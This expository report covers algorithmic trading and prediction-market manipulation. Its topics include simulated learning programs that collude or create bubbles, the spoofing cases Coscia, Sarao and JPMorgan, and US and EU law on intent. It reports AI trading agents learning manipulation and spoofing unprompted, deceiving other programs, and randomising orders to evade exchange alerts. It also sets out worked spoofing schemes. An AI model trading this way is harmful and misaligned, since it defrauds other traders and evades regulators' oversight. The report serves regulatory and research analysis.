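Other traders paid for the collusion. Each program earned about 54 per round in the model's units, with either little or heavy noise. With little noise, almost all of this came from the investors who ignored news. With heavy noise, those investors lost 88 of the combined 108, and the noise traders lost the other 20. The market also became less liquid, meaning that random orders caused larger imbalances, and prices became less informative. In the example, the cartel price reflects half of the news, while the competitive price reflects two thirds.

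Somebody reading the price as a forecast would see 55% instead of 56.7% when the true chance is 60%. Tacit collusion of this kind isn't manipulation, since nobody is trying to create a false price, but it could help a manipulator. If the few skilled traders who correct false prices used programs that had learned to hold back, they would undo less of each push a manipulator gave the price. Nobody seems to have simulated this combination. With little noise, the extra profit from collusion shrank as the number of speculators grew beyond about four, so the danger is greatest in markets that few skilled traders follow.

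### Programs that plan a bubble

In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), the same three economists then gave the programs the ability to plan. The paper describes a market with three main groups. A few informed speculators know what the asset is worth. Trend-followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Arbitrageurs bet against prices that are too high or too low, but their capacity is limited.

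The speculators in these simulations learned to together push the price beyond the asset's value, then sell at the trend-followers' expense. In a typical path described by Goldstein, good news raises the asset's value, and the speculators buy so much that the price rises further than the news justifies. Trend-followers buy too. The speculators then wind down their positions, and the price falls back to the asset's true value.

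To see where the profit comes from, suppose that every 100 contracts of net buying keep the price 1 cent above the asset's value.

1. The price and the value are both 50 cents. News raises the value to 54.
2. Two speculators buy 200 contracts each. The price goes to 58, which is 4 cents too high.
3. Trend-followers buy 75 contracts for every cent of the rise, or 600 in all. The speculators sell their 400 contracts in the same round. The trend-followers' purchases now keep the price 6 cents above the value, at 60.
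4. The rise has run out, so the trend-followers sell and the price returns to 54.

The speculators bought at 58 cents and sold at 60, for a joint profit of $8. The trend-followers bought at 60 cents and lose $36 if they sell at 54. Most of that loss goes to the other traders who sold to them at 60 or bought from them at 54.

The profit depends on how strongly the trend-followers react and how much the arbitrageurs can sell. If the trend-followers bought only 50 contracts for each cent of the rise, the speculators would sell at 58 and break even. At 25 contracts, the speculators would sell at 56 and lose $8. This agrees with Dou's finding that the speculators settle on creating bubbles when trend-following is strong. If the arbitrageurs could sell another 200 contracts in the third step, the price would be 58 instead of 60 and the speculators would make no profit.

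The number of speculators should also matter, because they face two problems. Once the bubble is large, each wants to sell before the others do. And if one speculator fails to buy at the start, no large bubble forms, which makes it hard to punish her. Dou reports that the programs coped with both problems by combining several price triggers, again without communicating. Speculators can also use the same method in reverse, driving a price too low and then buying.

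This is manipulation, unlike the collusion in the first paper, because the programs trade to create a price that their own information contradicts. It also produces a false forecast, but only as a by-product and only briefly, since the speculators need the price to be wrong just long enough to sell. Prediction markets have trend-followers too, and Polymarket's copying bots behave much like them when the trader they copy has just pushed up a price. But event contracts limit the scheme because they eventually settle and their price can't rise above $1, so a bubble in a contract priced at 90 cents has little room to grow.

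### Manipulation that nobody wrote into the program

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) built a simulated market in which some traders ignored the order book and others used it to predict prices. Using the order book helped traders when nobody was spoofing, but it also let a spoofer move the price in the direction she wanted. When traders could change strategy in response, fewer relied on the order book, but in most settings enough still did for spoofing to keep working. Wang and Wellman wrote the spoofing strategy themselves, so they tested whether spoofing works, not whether a program would discover it.

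In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) used a genetic algorithm, which tries out many trading rules, keeps the most profitable and varies them to produce new ones. He did not program it to manipulate the market, but the most profitable strategy it found was a form of manipulation.

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), one learning agent trading among small investors who followed each other discovered a repeating cycle of manipulation that nobody had programmed. As the title indicates, the cycle required square-root price impact, in which an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. If price moves are instead proportional to order size, buying and then selling the same amount tends to move the price up and back down by the same distance, leaving less to exploit.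 Whether a program learns to manipulate may therefore depend as much on how the market's prices respond to orders as on the program itself.

A profitable manipulation can exist without a trading program ever finding it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) tests whether programs can find one when trained on a limited amount of market data. The results suggest that reinforcement learning can find sequences of purchases and sales that profit from the trader's own effect on the price. According to the paper, such a program optimises its objective without distinguishing useful profits from those that damage the market. The paper's simulations had no order book and no rival strategic traders, either of which could make such sequences harder to find.

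Trading programs can also deceive other programs. In a simulation summarised by JOIM (2025), the conference series of an investment journal, better-informed programs created short-lived bubbles and distorted what less-informed programs learned. This deception is more lasting than spoofing because a program that learns the wrong lesson may keep making the same mistake, while a trader who falls for a spoofed order loses money on one trade.

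*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, October 2026) includes "manipulator" agents but provides much weaker evidence. The researchers trained three types of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They rewarded an arbitrageur for steady returns, a herd-follower for going along with recent price moves, and a manipulator for trading a lot. The herd-follower had short periods of heavy loss more often than the other agents, while the manipulator had the fewest but longest ones.

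These agents traded against recorded prices, which their orders could not change, and did not interact with one another. The "manipulator" therefore could not manipulate anything, and its results show only how a strategy of frequent trading performed. The researchers also based these findings on one training run for each setup and on looking at the charts. In two of the three currencies, one version of the arbitrageur learned to hold nothing. Aldridge and colleagues fairly describe the results as a source of hypotheses to test.

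*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), a theoretical paper published a month later, models a market in which trades move prices. Each price change on an automated market maker is the sum of random news and a push of fixed size from trades. The push is in the same direction as the last price change if herd-followers dominate, and in the opposite direction if traders who bet against the last change dominate. The two markets are equally volatile, so a regulator who watches only volatility can't tell them apart. But when the push is as large as a typical piece of news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 rounds on average in the herding market and 1.2 rounds in the other.

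A regulator can distinguish them by counting how often a price change has the same direction as the one before it. If the push is a third of the size of typical news, then by Aldridge's formula 243 rounds, or about ten days of hourly prices, is enough for the count to give the right answer at least 95% of the time. The count could show that a market is prone to bubbles, but not who is causing them.

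Aldridge also shows that profit-seeking agents will join the herd instead of betting against it. This result, which seems to contradict the theory that traders correct false prices for profit, depends on how the model's traders get paid. They close every position one round later, and nothing pulls the price back towards a true value. A trader who bets against the herd in a prediction market can wait for settlement, so the model fits long-dated contracts, where waiting is costly, better than those about to settle.

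### From simulated markets to real ones

The programs in Dou and colleagues' first paper are simple. Each state in their tables combines one of 31 price levels with one of 10 asset values for each of two rounds, which makes 3,100 states (31 × 10 × 10). With 15 possible orders in each state, a table has 46,500 entries. A real trader would have to consider the news, other markets, the order book and the time left until settlement, which is far too much for a table.

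Training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, which at one round per second would last between eight months and about 1,600 years. A contract that settled every hour would provide fewer than 9,000 rounds a year, and a presidential election provides one every four years. The simulated market also followed the same rules throughout. Real markets change as traders, fees and public interest change, so a strategy that took 20 million rounds to learn could be out of date before the program had learned it.

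A firm could train its program in a simulation before letting it trade in a real market. This would solve the problem of time, but the program would learn to exploit the simulation, which may differ from the real market. Yang (2025), discussing the paper at a workshop, described its question as how the algorithms behave "once learning has stabilized". In a changing market, a program's learning may never stabilize.

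The simulations also had no surveillance, so no exchange froze accounts and no regulator imposed fines. In principle, Q-learning could count a fine as a negative profit, but if fines were rare, a program might profit from manipulation thousands of times before the first one. Over-pruning suggests that one large fine could instead make a program stop using a strategy for good. The outcome would depend on the size of the fine, how soon it came, and whether the program could connect it with the trades that caused it.

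Dou and colleagues call their work a qualitative proof of concept and acknowledge that current trading programs may not rely on Q-learning alone. But the price-trigger collusion grew stronger when the programs had more information about past rounds, and it survived when the market maker used Q-learning and when the two speculators had different values of α. Programs that could choose their own α tended to settle on relatively crude learning, which was more profitable for both. With heavy noise, though, a program that learned more accurately than its rival could profit at the rival's expense. A firm with a better program would want to use it, and that could break up the collusion.

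Goldstein argues that researchers have much less reason to worry about whether laboratory results carry over when they study algorithms instead of people. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in real life because they know they are in an experiment, but algorithms, he says, "do not know the difference between the two".

He is right about Q-learning. The program only has a table, and nothing in the table records whether the money is real. The argument is less safe for traders run by language models, which might recognise a test. But even a program that follows the same formula in a simulation and a real market can behave differently in each, because its behaviour depends on its surroundings. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, the same algorithm punished cheating when there was little noise and ignored it when there was a lot. Applying either result to Kalshi would require measuring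 how much noise there is, how many informed traders compete there and how their programs learn. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

The closest evidence from real markets is about the prices of goods. Dou and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations by Assad and others, which indicates that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion and higher prices outside the laboratory. Petrol stations set their own prices and can see what their rivals charge. In a financial market, traders have to infer what rivals are doing from a price that also contains noise, so collusion should be harder to sustain. The simulations are good evidence that programs can learn to collude or manipulate without being instructed to, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

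### If the reward were someone else's belief

Nearly all of these programs sought trading profit. The main exception is the simulated manipulator in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2023), which held contracts whose value depended on a benchmark. A benchmark is a published figure, calculated here from market trades, that determines payments under other contracts. Using reinforcement learning, the manipulator learned to trade in ways that moved the benchmark in its favour. It did worse in the market itself, but its gains on the contracts it held more than made up for this.

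This is an outside incentive in all but one respect. The benchmark is a formula, so it always responds to trades in the same way. A voter or donor may not notice a price, or may not believe it. To make a program pursue belief, its owner would have to replace the profit in the Q-learning formula with something like this:

reward = trading profit + k × (what people believe after seeing the price)

Here k is how many dollars the owner would pay for each point of belief. A program with this reward would treat a trading loss as an expense, much like the well-funded manipulators in Deck, Lin and Porter's experiment. It would try to keep the false price in place until the vote or the donation, because a price that fell back would stop persuading people. The planning programs, by contrast, created a bubble and then sold. Trend-followers would still be useful to this program because they would bear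 part of the cost of keeping the price in place.

Learning to manipulate beliefs would be harder for the program than learning to trade for profit. It gets quick, exact feedback on a trade's profit, but it has to measure beliefs through polls or donations, which change for many other reasons. Suppose a campaign's daily donations typically vary by $10,000 either way, and a higher price brings in another $2,000 a day. Telling the effect apart from chance would take about 200 days with the higher price and 200 without it. A Q-learning program could easily spend heavily to raise the price, record a fall in donations that had an unrelated cause, and never try it again. This over-pruning would make it less likely to manipulate.

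The owner could avoid this difficulty by rewarding the program for the price itself, on the assumption that people will believe the price they see. The price responds to every order at once, so the program would learn almost immediately that buying works. Take the automated market maker that starts at 50 cents with 1,000 contracts of each kind, and suppose the program earns $5 for each cent it adds to the price. Raising the price to 60 cents earns $50 and loses an expected $21 on trades, while raising it to 80 cents earns $150 and loses an expected $250. The program would therefore learn to make moderate pushes, which are also the kind that lasted for weeks on Manifold.

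An owner might set up such a reward by accident. If the company in the earlier product-launch example judged its software partly by the price of the launch contract, it would be rewarding the software for raising that price. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a 2024 speech published by the Bank of England, Hall warned that the incentives of trading agents could diverge from those of regulators and the public. In this example, they would also diverge from the company's own aim. A planning program might buy the contract to raise its price without ever having tried this before, if it could predict how the order would change the price.

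## Spoofing law and the proof of intent

A program whose reward depends on a contract's price can raise that price more cheaply by spoofing than by buying. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled. US law bans it, but prosecutors must prove that the trader had this intent when she placed the order. They have done so with programmers' testimony, colleagues' accounts and private notes. There might be no such evidence if a program learned to spoof by trial and error.

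### How a spoof deceives other traders

Suppose a trader wants to sell 200 contracts worth about 40 cents each. The highest bid is 38 cents and the lowest offer is 42. She offers her contracts at 41 cents, then bids 37 cents for 4,000 more that she doesn't want.

| Orders in the book | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell at 42 cents | 600 | 600 |
| Offers to sell at 41 cents | 0 | 200 (genuine) |
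| Bids to buy at 38 cents | 600 | 600 |
| Bids to buy at 37 cents | 0 | 4,000 (spoof) |

Another trader's program compares the two sides of the book. In its past data, the price usually rose by 2 cents within a minute when bids outnumbered offers by more than four to one. The book now has 4,600 bids and 800 offers, so the program predicts a price of 42 cents and buys her 200 contracts at 41. She then cancels the 4,000 bids. She has received $82, compared with the $76 she would have received by selling to the highest bidder. She can run the scheme in reverse to buy the contracts back cheaply.

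The program's rule works in an honest market, because people who bid for large amounts often have a reason to. But the order book doesn't show whether a trader wants her bids to be filled. She takes a small risk by placing them. They are behind 600 better ones, but if bad news brought a very large seller before she cancelled, she could end up paying $1,480 for 4,000 contracts that had just lost much of their value.

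Michael Coscia's software ran both halves of this scheme in about two-thirds of a second. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction and described one round in copper futures. The software offered five contracts for sale and placed large bids at rising prices below that offer. Once the five had sold, it offered 184 contracts at falling prices and bought five back one price step lower. Coscia repeated this tens of thousands of times over ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million.

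A spoofer who wants to influence the public can target the displayed number instead of other traders. Suppose a site displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. If these are 30 and 60 cents, it shows 45%. A new bid at 56 cents raises the figure to 58% without any trade. This bid is riskier than the ones at 37 cents because it is the best price available to anyone who wants to sell.

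### Intent in US law and false signals in EU law

Congress banned spoofing in 2010, in section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which defines it as placing an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The ban applies to trading on platforms registered with the CFTC, which include Kalshi but probably not Polymarket's larger overseas site. CFTC guidance also counts orders meant to overload an exchange's quotation system as spoofing, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *To Spoof or Not to Spoof* (2019).

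Cancelling an order is legal, and Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of theirs. The Seventh Circuit replied that the crime depends on the trader's intent when she places the order. Someone who bids for 4,000 contracts and withdraws the bid when a bad poll comes out has done nothing wrong, because she would have bought them if the poll had been good. Prosecutors do not have to show that the price moved.

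In the clause just before the spoofing clause, Congress banned "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading at the close of the market, as quoted in *Deterring Disruption in the Derivatives Markets*. The spoofing clause mentions only intent, and the CFTC interpreted it in 2013 guidance as requiring more than recklessness.

*Was That Trader Really 'Spoofing'* (2016), by the US law firm Thompson Coburn, argues for a still narrower reading, under which spoofing requires an unconditional intention to cancel. On that view, someone who plans to cancel only if the price falls is not a spoofer. The Seventh Circuit's opinion a year later is close to this, since it describes Coscia as intending to cancel his large orders whatever happened.

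The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, defines manipulation first by an order's effect. Under Article 12, an order is manipulation if it "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. The article expressly covers orders that algorithms place and cancel. A trader has a defence if she shows that she had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. An annex lists warning signs for investigators, but these are not necessarily manipulation in themselves.

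A court could find the 4,000 bids in the example unlawful under either law. The laws differ when a program's orders mislead people without anyone intending it. Even so, European authorities look for evidence of intent. Britain uses the same article against spoofers. Patomak's *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm* reports that a British tribunal upheld bans and fines for three bond-futures traders in July 2025 after finding their strategy "dishonest".

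### Proof from the design of a program

Coscia's defence was that his large orders were real, since anyone could have traded against them while they were in the order book. His trading software was strong evidence against him. Its designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had wanted it to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as another trader filled part of one, or once the small orders on the other side had sold. These rules left almost no way for a large order to trade in full.

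His trading records fitted that design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), other traders filled 35.61% of his small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Fewer than 1% of his large orders stayed in the order book for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* cautions that the court also relied on Park's testimony, so the case may not establish that statistics alone are enough for a conviction.

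Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, left similar evidence. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept four to six very large offers in the order book for E-mini futures (contracts on the S&P 500 share index). It placed them at least three or four price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so buyers rarely reached them. On May 6, 2010, the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. At one point those orders made up 20–29% of all the offers in the book.

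That was the day of the "flash crash", when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance of orders, but it is unclear how much he contributed to the crash. Fortune (2016) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, first blamed a mutual fund's large sale, and that the CME disputed this. Fortune also reported that the British judge who rejected Sarao's arguments against extradition doubted that he was mostly to blame.

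His intent was much clearer. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that he had kept videos of himself trading and had emailed a programmer about wanting to "spoof" the market down. He pleaded guilty, and the CFTC obtained an order for more than $38 million. He received only a year of home detention because he had helped the government identify other spoofers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He also testified against his former programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, but The National's *British flash crash trader sentenced to home incarceration for one year* reports that the case ended in an acquittal. Someone who builds a spoofing tool may therefore be harder to convict than the person who uses it.

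### Proof from patterns and colleagues

Traders who spoof by hand leave no program to inspect. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920.2 million for hundreds of thousands of spoof orders that its traders had placed in precious metals and Treasury futures over at least eight years. The CFTC (2020) divided the sum into $436 million in penalties, $312 million for the victims and $172 million in surrendered profits.

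Two of the bank's metals traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, went to trial and argued that their trading had innocent explanations. The Seventh Circuit upheld their convictions in *United States v. Michael Nowak* (2025), citing testimony from three former colleagues who had admitted to spoofing and said they had watched the two men do it. One recalled Smith explaining that "size moves the market" and complaining when somebody filled his spoof orders. Another said that before an internal review, Nowak had coached him to remember that they had intended every order to be filled.

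An expert witness added figures from 100 episodes. In the table below, the fill rate is the share of orders or contracts that traded.

| Trader | Fill rate of genuine orders | Fill rate of spoof orders | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia (on the CME) | 35.61% | 0.08% | Cancelling rules, programmer's testimony |
| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% | Colleagues' testimony, chat messages |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% | Colleagues' testimony, chat messages |
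| Falloon | about 88% | about 2% | Timing and size of orders |

If investigators choose episodes because they look like spoofing, that selection partly explains a low fill rate. But the court noted that the two men's wider trading showed the same pattern.

Brett Falloon's case relied most heavily on such inferences. In September 2025 he and his firm settled with the CFTC (2025) for $200,000 over spoofing in share-index futures in 2022, and he accepted a 12-month trading ban. Patomak gives the fill rates, which aren't quite comparable because one counts orders that received any fill and the other counts contracts. Falloon also often priced his genuine orders to trade immediately, which would give any trader a high fill rate. A 2% fill rate is also no lower than the rate Coscia attributed to ordinary high-frequency traders.

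The timing of the cancellations is better evidence. Falloon cancelled his spoof orders, which contained five times as many contracts as his genuine ones, once the genuine orders had filled. An honest trader who has just sold 200 contracts and also has a bid in the book has, if anything, more reason to keep the bid, because she now has fewer contracts. A spoofer no longer needs the bid once her genuine order has filled. One such cancellation could easily be a coincidence, but hundreds of them are hard to explain that way.

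The CFTC has also settled cases with far fewer episodes. Its order of May 1, 2026, *In the Matter of Sidney Lebental*, covers about 50 episodes between January and September 2019, or roughly one every four trading days. Lebental, who ran a trading desk at a bank in New York, usually placed his genuine orders in Treasury bonds and his spoof orders in futures whose prices move with those bonds. He paid $200,000 and accepted a one-month trading ban without admitting or denying the findings. The order gives no fill rates, so it is hard to judge from it what the CFTC could have proved in court.

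His method would suit prediction markets, because the same event often trades on several platforms. A trader could place fake bids on Kalshi and sell contracts on Polymarket, and each platform would see only half the scheme.

Inferring intent from trading patterns is open to challenge when cancelling orders is common. In 2023 the CFTC accused Logista Advisors, an energy trading firm, and its chief executive of spoofing oil and gas futures between January and April 2020. On average, the alleged spoof orders made up more than 80% of the contracts bid for or offered at their price. The defendants replied that no document supported the charge, that the CFTC relied mainly on an economist who had never traded commodity futures, and that other traders' orders in those fast-moving markets looked the same. According to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy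 Trading Firm* (2025), the CFTC agreed in December 2025 to drop the case permanently.

The two sides settled, so no court ruled on whether the statistics were enough. A judge had earlier let the case go ahead, so the theory was at least legally sound. Juries can also reject spoofing cases. The only criminal spoofing trial of 2018 ended in an acquittal, according to *Anti-Spoofing Enforcement 2018 Year in Review* (2019).

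### Notes that a program might not write

Mingran Wang, a day trader in California, left extensive evidence of his intent. In June 2026 he pleaded guilty to securities fraud and settled a parallel civil case. According to the SEC (2026), he had spoofed the shares of more than 150 thinly traded foreign companies since 2021 and made about $1.3 million.

One morning in January 2023, he placed and cancelled a series of offers to sell shares of a Japanese company. Each offer was for 100 shares and worth less than $750. The lowest offer fell from $7.38 to $7.04 in 27 seconds. He then bought 4,400 shares at about $6.87 through another broker, mostly halfway between the best bid and offer. The next day he did the reverse and sold them at $7.15 or more, for a profit of about $1,270. His trades were the only ones in those shares on either day. A few small orders could have the same effect in a thin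 prediction market.

According to notes on Wang's computer, hiding was the most important thing. He planned to randomise the size and timing of his trades, accept some losses and, if asked about an order, say he had forgotten it. The notes also referred to a Wikipedia page on spoofing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that notes and search histories can be powerful evidence of intent.

Randomising which orders to cancel, and when, might have worked against a case based only on statistics. If a spoofer lets one in ten of her large orders fill and sometimes leaves the others in place for an hour, her record looks much more like an ordinary trader's. A program penalised for setting off exchange alerts could learn to do the same, and there might be no written notes to show intent.

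### An agent that learned to spoof

Suppose a firm trains a trading agent by rewarding it for profit, and after millions of rounds of practice the agent regularly places large bids, sells, and cancels the bids. Nobody at the firm asked for spoofing, so there is no instruction like the one Coscia gave Park. Learning programs have found other forms of manipulation in simulations without being told to look for them.

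An investigator could still establish what the bids are for. She could run the agent in a simulated market where other traders cannot see its orders. If it stops placing large bids, it was placing them only for the reaction they caused. She could also check how often it lets a large bid fill when it has the chance. If a language model runs the agent, there may be a written record of its reasoning before each order. That record could resemble Wang's notes, but it may not accurately describe why the model acted.

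This evidence would show that the orders worked as a spoof, but the statute applies to a "person" who acts with intent. Software is not a legal person, and although the firm is one, nobody there had the intent. The agent's rules may also be less absolute than Coscia's. If it lets large bids fill in 5% of situations, because the contract is then cheap enough to keep, a defence lawyer could argue that some of its bids were genuine.

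One option is to hold the firm responsible for what it knew or recklessly ignored. A manager who reads the log and leaves the agent running knows what its next large bid is for. But liability based on knowledge alone would give firms a reason not to look, whereas a recklessness rule would also cover a manager who saw the warning signs and chose not to read the log. The CFTC (2023) found that the oil trader Adam Cobb-Webb "knew or recklessly disregarded" that his orders would create a false appearance of market depth, and its order against Lebental contains a similar phrase. In both cases, though, the CFTC also found that the trader intended to cancel, so neither shows that recklessness alone would be enough. Recklessness is a better standard for large trading firms, which can hardly call the danger unforeseeable now, but somebody who rents a ready-made agent for $50 a month may really not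 know about it.

Another is a duty to test and supervise. Registered firms must already supervise their traders, and JPMorgan's brokerage arm broke that rule by failing to act on its own surveillance alerts and on a trader's allegations. Firms also answer for what employees do on their behalf. Tower Research Capital paid $67.4 million in 2019 for spoofing that the CFTC (2019) said it committed "by and through" three former traders. Regulators could extend both principles to software and require firms to test an agent before using it, keep its order records, and shut it down when it triggers an alert.

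Tests can miss rare behaviour. If an agent spoofs in one of every 10,000 situations, a test of 1,000 situations has about a 10% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000. An agent that keeps learning may also start to spoof after it has passed. The present duty also applies only to registered firms, and neither Lebental nor Falloon's firm was registered.

Regulators could instead make the firm liable for the effects of its agent's orders, as the European regulation partly does. The firm would be fined if those orders created a false picture of demand, regardless of what anyone there knew. This avoids the question of intent, but it could punish honest traders. An honest trader who bids for 20,000 contracts and cancels when a new poll appears has also left a misleading signal in the order book for a time. If such traders feared a fine, they would place smaller orders, which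 would make the market easier to manipulate.

This objection would be weaker if liability for effects only required repaying profits. Courts can estimate the amount, since the Seventh Circuit accepted Coscia's gain as a stand-in for his victims' losses, which could not be calculated from thousands of anonymous trades. Fines could then be reserved for firms that skipped the tests or ignored alerts. This seems more workable than trying to find intent in a table of numbers. But it would do little against an agent that spoofs to influence the public, because that agent may have no profit to repay.

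### Buying with real money to mislead the public

A trader who simply buys at too high a price leaves no cancelled orders. In the earlier example, a buyer spent $3,810 on 8,000 contracts and raised the price from 40 cents to 55. She wanted every order to fill, so she did not spoof, even if her only aim was to create a headline.

US law separately forbids manipulating a price or attempting to, and this older ban has also covered some spoofing. Sarao's conduct on the day of the flash crash was found to be manipulation, because the spoofing findings cover only the period from July 2011. Courts have traditionally required proof that the trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that she caused it to be artificial, and that she intended to. The buyer of the 8,000 contracts could clearly influence the price, and her emails might prove her intent. It would be harder to show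 that a price she really paid was artificial.

In 2009, a federal court in Texas rejected prosecutors' charge that propane traders had misled the market with high bids. The court held that the bids were not misleading, because the traders were willing and able to honour them and did so. It viewed the bids as part of legitimate supply and demand. The Seventh Circuit discussed the case in its Coscia opinion and did not dispute this reasoning. It said only that Coscia's case was different because his program avoided trading on its large orders.

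One could reply that demand is not legitimate if the buyer wants the contracts only because other people will see the price. Some exchanges take that position. CME Rule 432, which the Seventh Circuit quotes in the Nowak case, forbids purchases made "for the purpose of upsetting the equilibrium of the market". An exchange can discipline a trader under such a rule but cannot imprison her. A trader who tries and fails to manipulate the price could still face criminal liability, since the jury convicted Smith and Nowak of attempted price manipulation, according to the Department of Justice. But their case involved spoof orders, and no court appears to have decided whether a real purchase meant only to change the public's beliefs is manipulation.

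The CFTC's anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, is broader in one respect, because it covers reckless as well as intentional deception. The agency adopted it in July 2011, as *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al* records. In March 2026 the CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller, speaking mainly about insider trading, said that the rule applies to event contracts. Clifford Chance's *CFTC Enforcement Director Outlines Enforcement Priorities, Addresses Prediction Market Insider Trading* (2026) notes that courts are still considering the legal basis for this.

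The rule requires deception, and it is unclear what an honest-looking purchase misrepresents. A spoofer implies that she wants to trade when she doesn't, but the buyer of the 8,000 contracts implies only that she will pay 55 cents, which is true. Prosecutors could argue that she also misled everyone who thought the price resulted from ordinary supply and demand. The Seventh Circuit reasoned similarly when it likened spoofing to frauds that undermine the integrity of a market, but the traders in that case meant to cancel their orders.

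The criminal fraud statutes, which prosecutors used against Coscia and the JPMorgan traders, are also limited to schemes to obtain money or property. If the buyer raised a candidate's price to attract $5,000 in donations, prosecutors could argue that she was after the donors' money. But if she did it to keep the other side's voters at home, she took no money from them, and the traders who sold to her at inflated prices gained.

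A manipulator's other conduct may be easier to punish than her buying. If she trades contracts among her own accounts to make the market look busy, she breaks a separate ban on wash sales. The company whose agent raised its launch contract to 75 cents then quoted that price to investors whose money it wanted, without telling them that its own purchases had produced it. That puts the company at greater legal risk than a buyer who says nothing and waits for reporters to notice the price.

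## Contracts whose outcome can be moved, and the rules on them

A manipulator who buys at too high a price normally loses money to the traders who bet against her, because the contract pays according to what happened. That changes if she can alter the event or the source that reports it. Suppose she buys 10,000 contracts at 40 cents each and then makes the event happen. She collects $10,000 on contracts she bought for $4,000, and the people who sold to her lose, even if 40% was a fair estimate before she interfered. After a few losses like that, skilled traders have good reason to avoid the contract, which makes its price easier to move.

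### The susceptibility test

Core Principle 3 of the US Commodity Exchange Act allows registered exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Without the word "readily", the rule could exclude almost every contract, since somebody with enough money or power could influence almost any event.

The exchange applies this test first, through a procedure called self-certification. It sends the CFTC a description of the contract and an explanation of how it complies with the law. It does not need the agency's approval, and can usually open trading on the next business day. The CFTC can object later, but in the meantime the exchange is judging a product it hopes to earn fees from. JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* describes exchanges as "front-line regulators" of their own markets.

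On March 12, 2026, the CFTC's Division of Market Oversight reminded exchanges of the test in a staff advisory. The advisory warned about contracts "based on the actions of a single individual or small group", according to InGame, a gambling news site. Regulatory Oversight, a legal blog, read the advisory as telling exchanges to avoid any contract whose outcome one person can easily manipulate. It also argued that the core principles, taken together, seem to rule out contracts on war and assassination, because an exchange has no way to police such events. The CFTC has not ruled those contracts out, and under its newest rule it judges them individually.

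Exchanges also self-certify the rewards they pay to attract traders, but for these the CFTC has ten business days to review the plan. In August 2026 its staff warned that some of these programmes could encourage wash trading (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*). The chain of trades on US job growth at Polymarket illustrates the risk. It produced about 93,000 contracts of volume from less than $100, so a reward of a tenth of a cent per contract would have paid the traders about $93 in less than a day.

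### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), a study from Stanford University and Singapore Management University, found strong signs that some traders were moving the price of Bitcoin itself to win these bets.

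To do this, a trader buys "up" contracts and, just before the window closes, buys enough Bitcoin to lift its price above the starting level. She then sells the Bitcoin, probably at a small loss. Until August 2026, the contract settled on a single reading of a price feed that combines many exchanges. A price jump on the largest exchange, Binance, can move this feed because traders who profit from price differences between exchanges quickly spread the jump to the rest.

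The researchers compared trading on Binance before and after the contract's launch on February 12, 2026. The imbalance between purchases and sales in the last ten seconds of each window was about 50% larger after the launch. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of windows when the contract was priced near even, where a small push to the price is most likely to change the winner. Within ten seconds of the close, about a quarter of the final price move had reversed in the near-even windows and about a tenth in the others.

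Dai and colleagues then took the tenth of windows with the largest final burst of trading relative to the window's usual level, about 1,600 in all, and classed them as manipulated. In this table, the first two rows count only bursts that went against the favourite:

| | Normal windows | Windows with a large final burst |
|---|---|---|
| Underdog wins when the odds are near even | 41% | 65% |
| Side priced at 90–100% loses | 1% | 34% |
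| Share of windows that fall overnight | 40% | 56% |
| Share of windows that fall on a weekend | 27% | 44% |

Bitcoin trading is thin overnight and at weekends, so the same push moves the price further. If a push raises the underdog's chance from 41% to 65%, as in the first row, a trader who holds 10,000 contracts on the underdog gains $2,400 on average, minus whatever she loses on the Bitcoin.

The bursts are better evidence of manipulation than the upsets, because they appeared when the contract launched and were largest where moving the price could change the winner. The upsets alone don't prove manipulation, since any large late order against the favourite makes an upset more likely, including an honest order from someone reacting to news. Most of the price movement also remained ten seconds later, which is consistent with honest trading.

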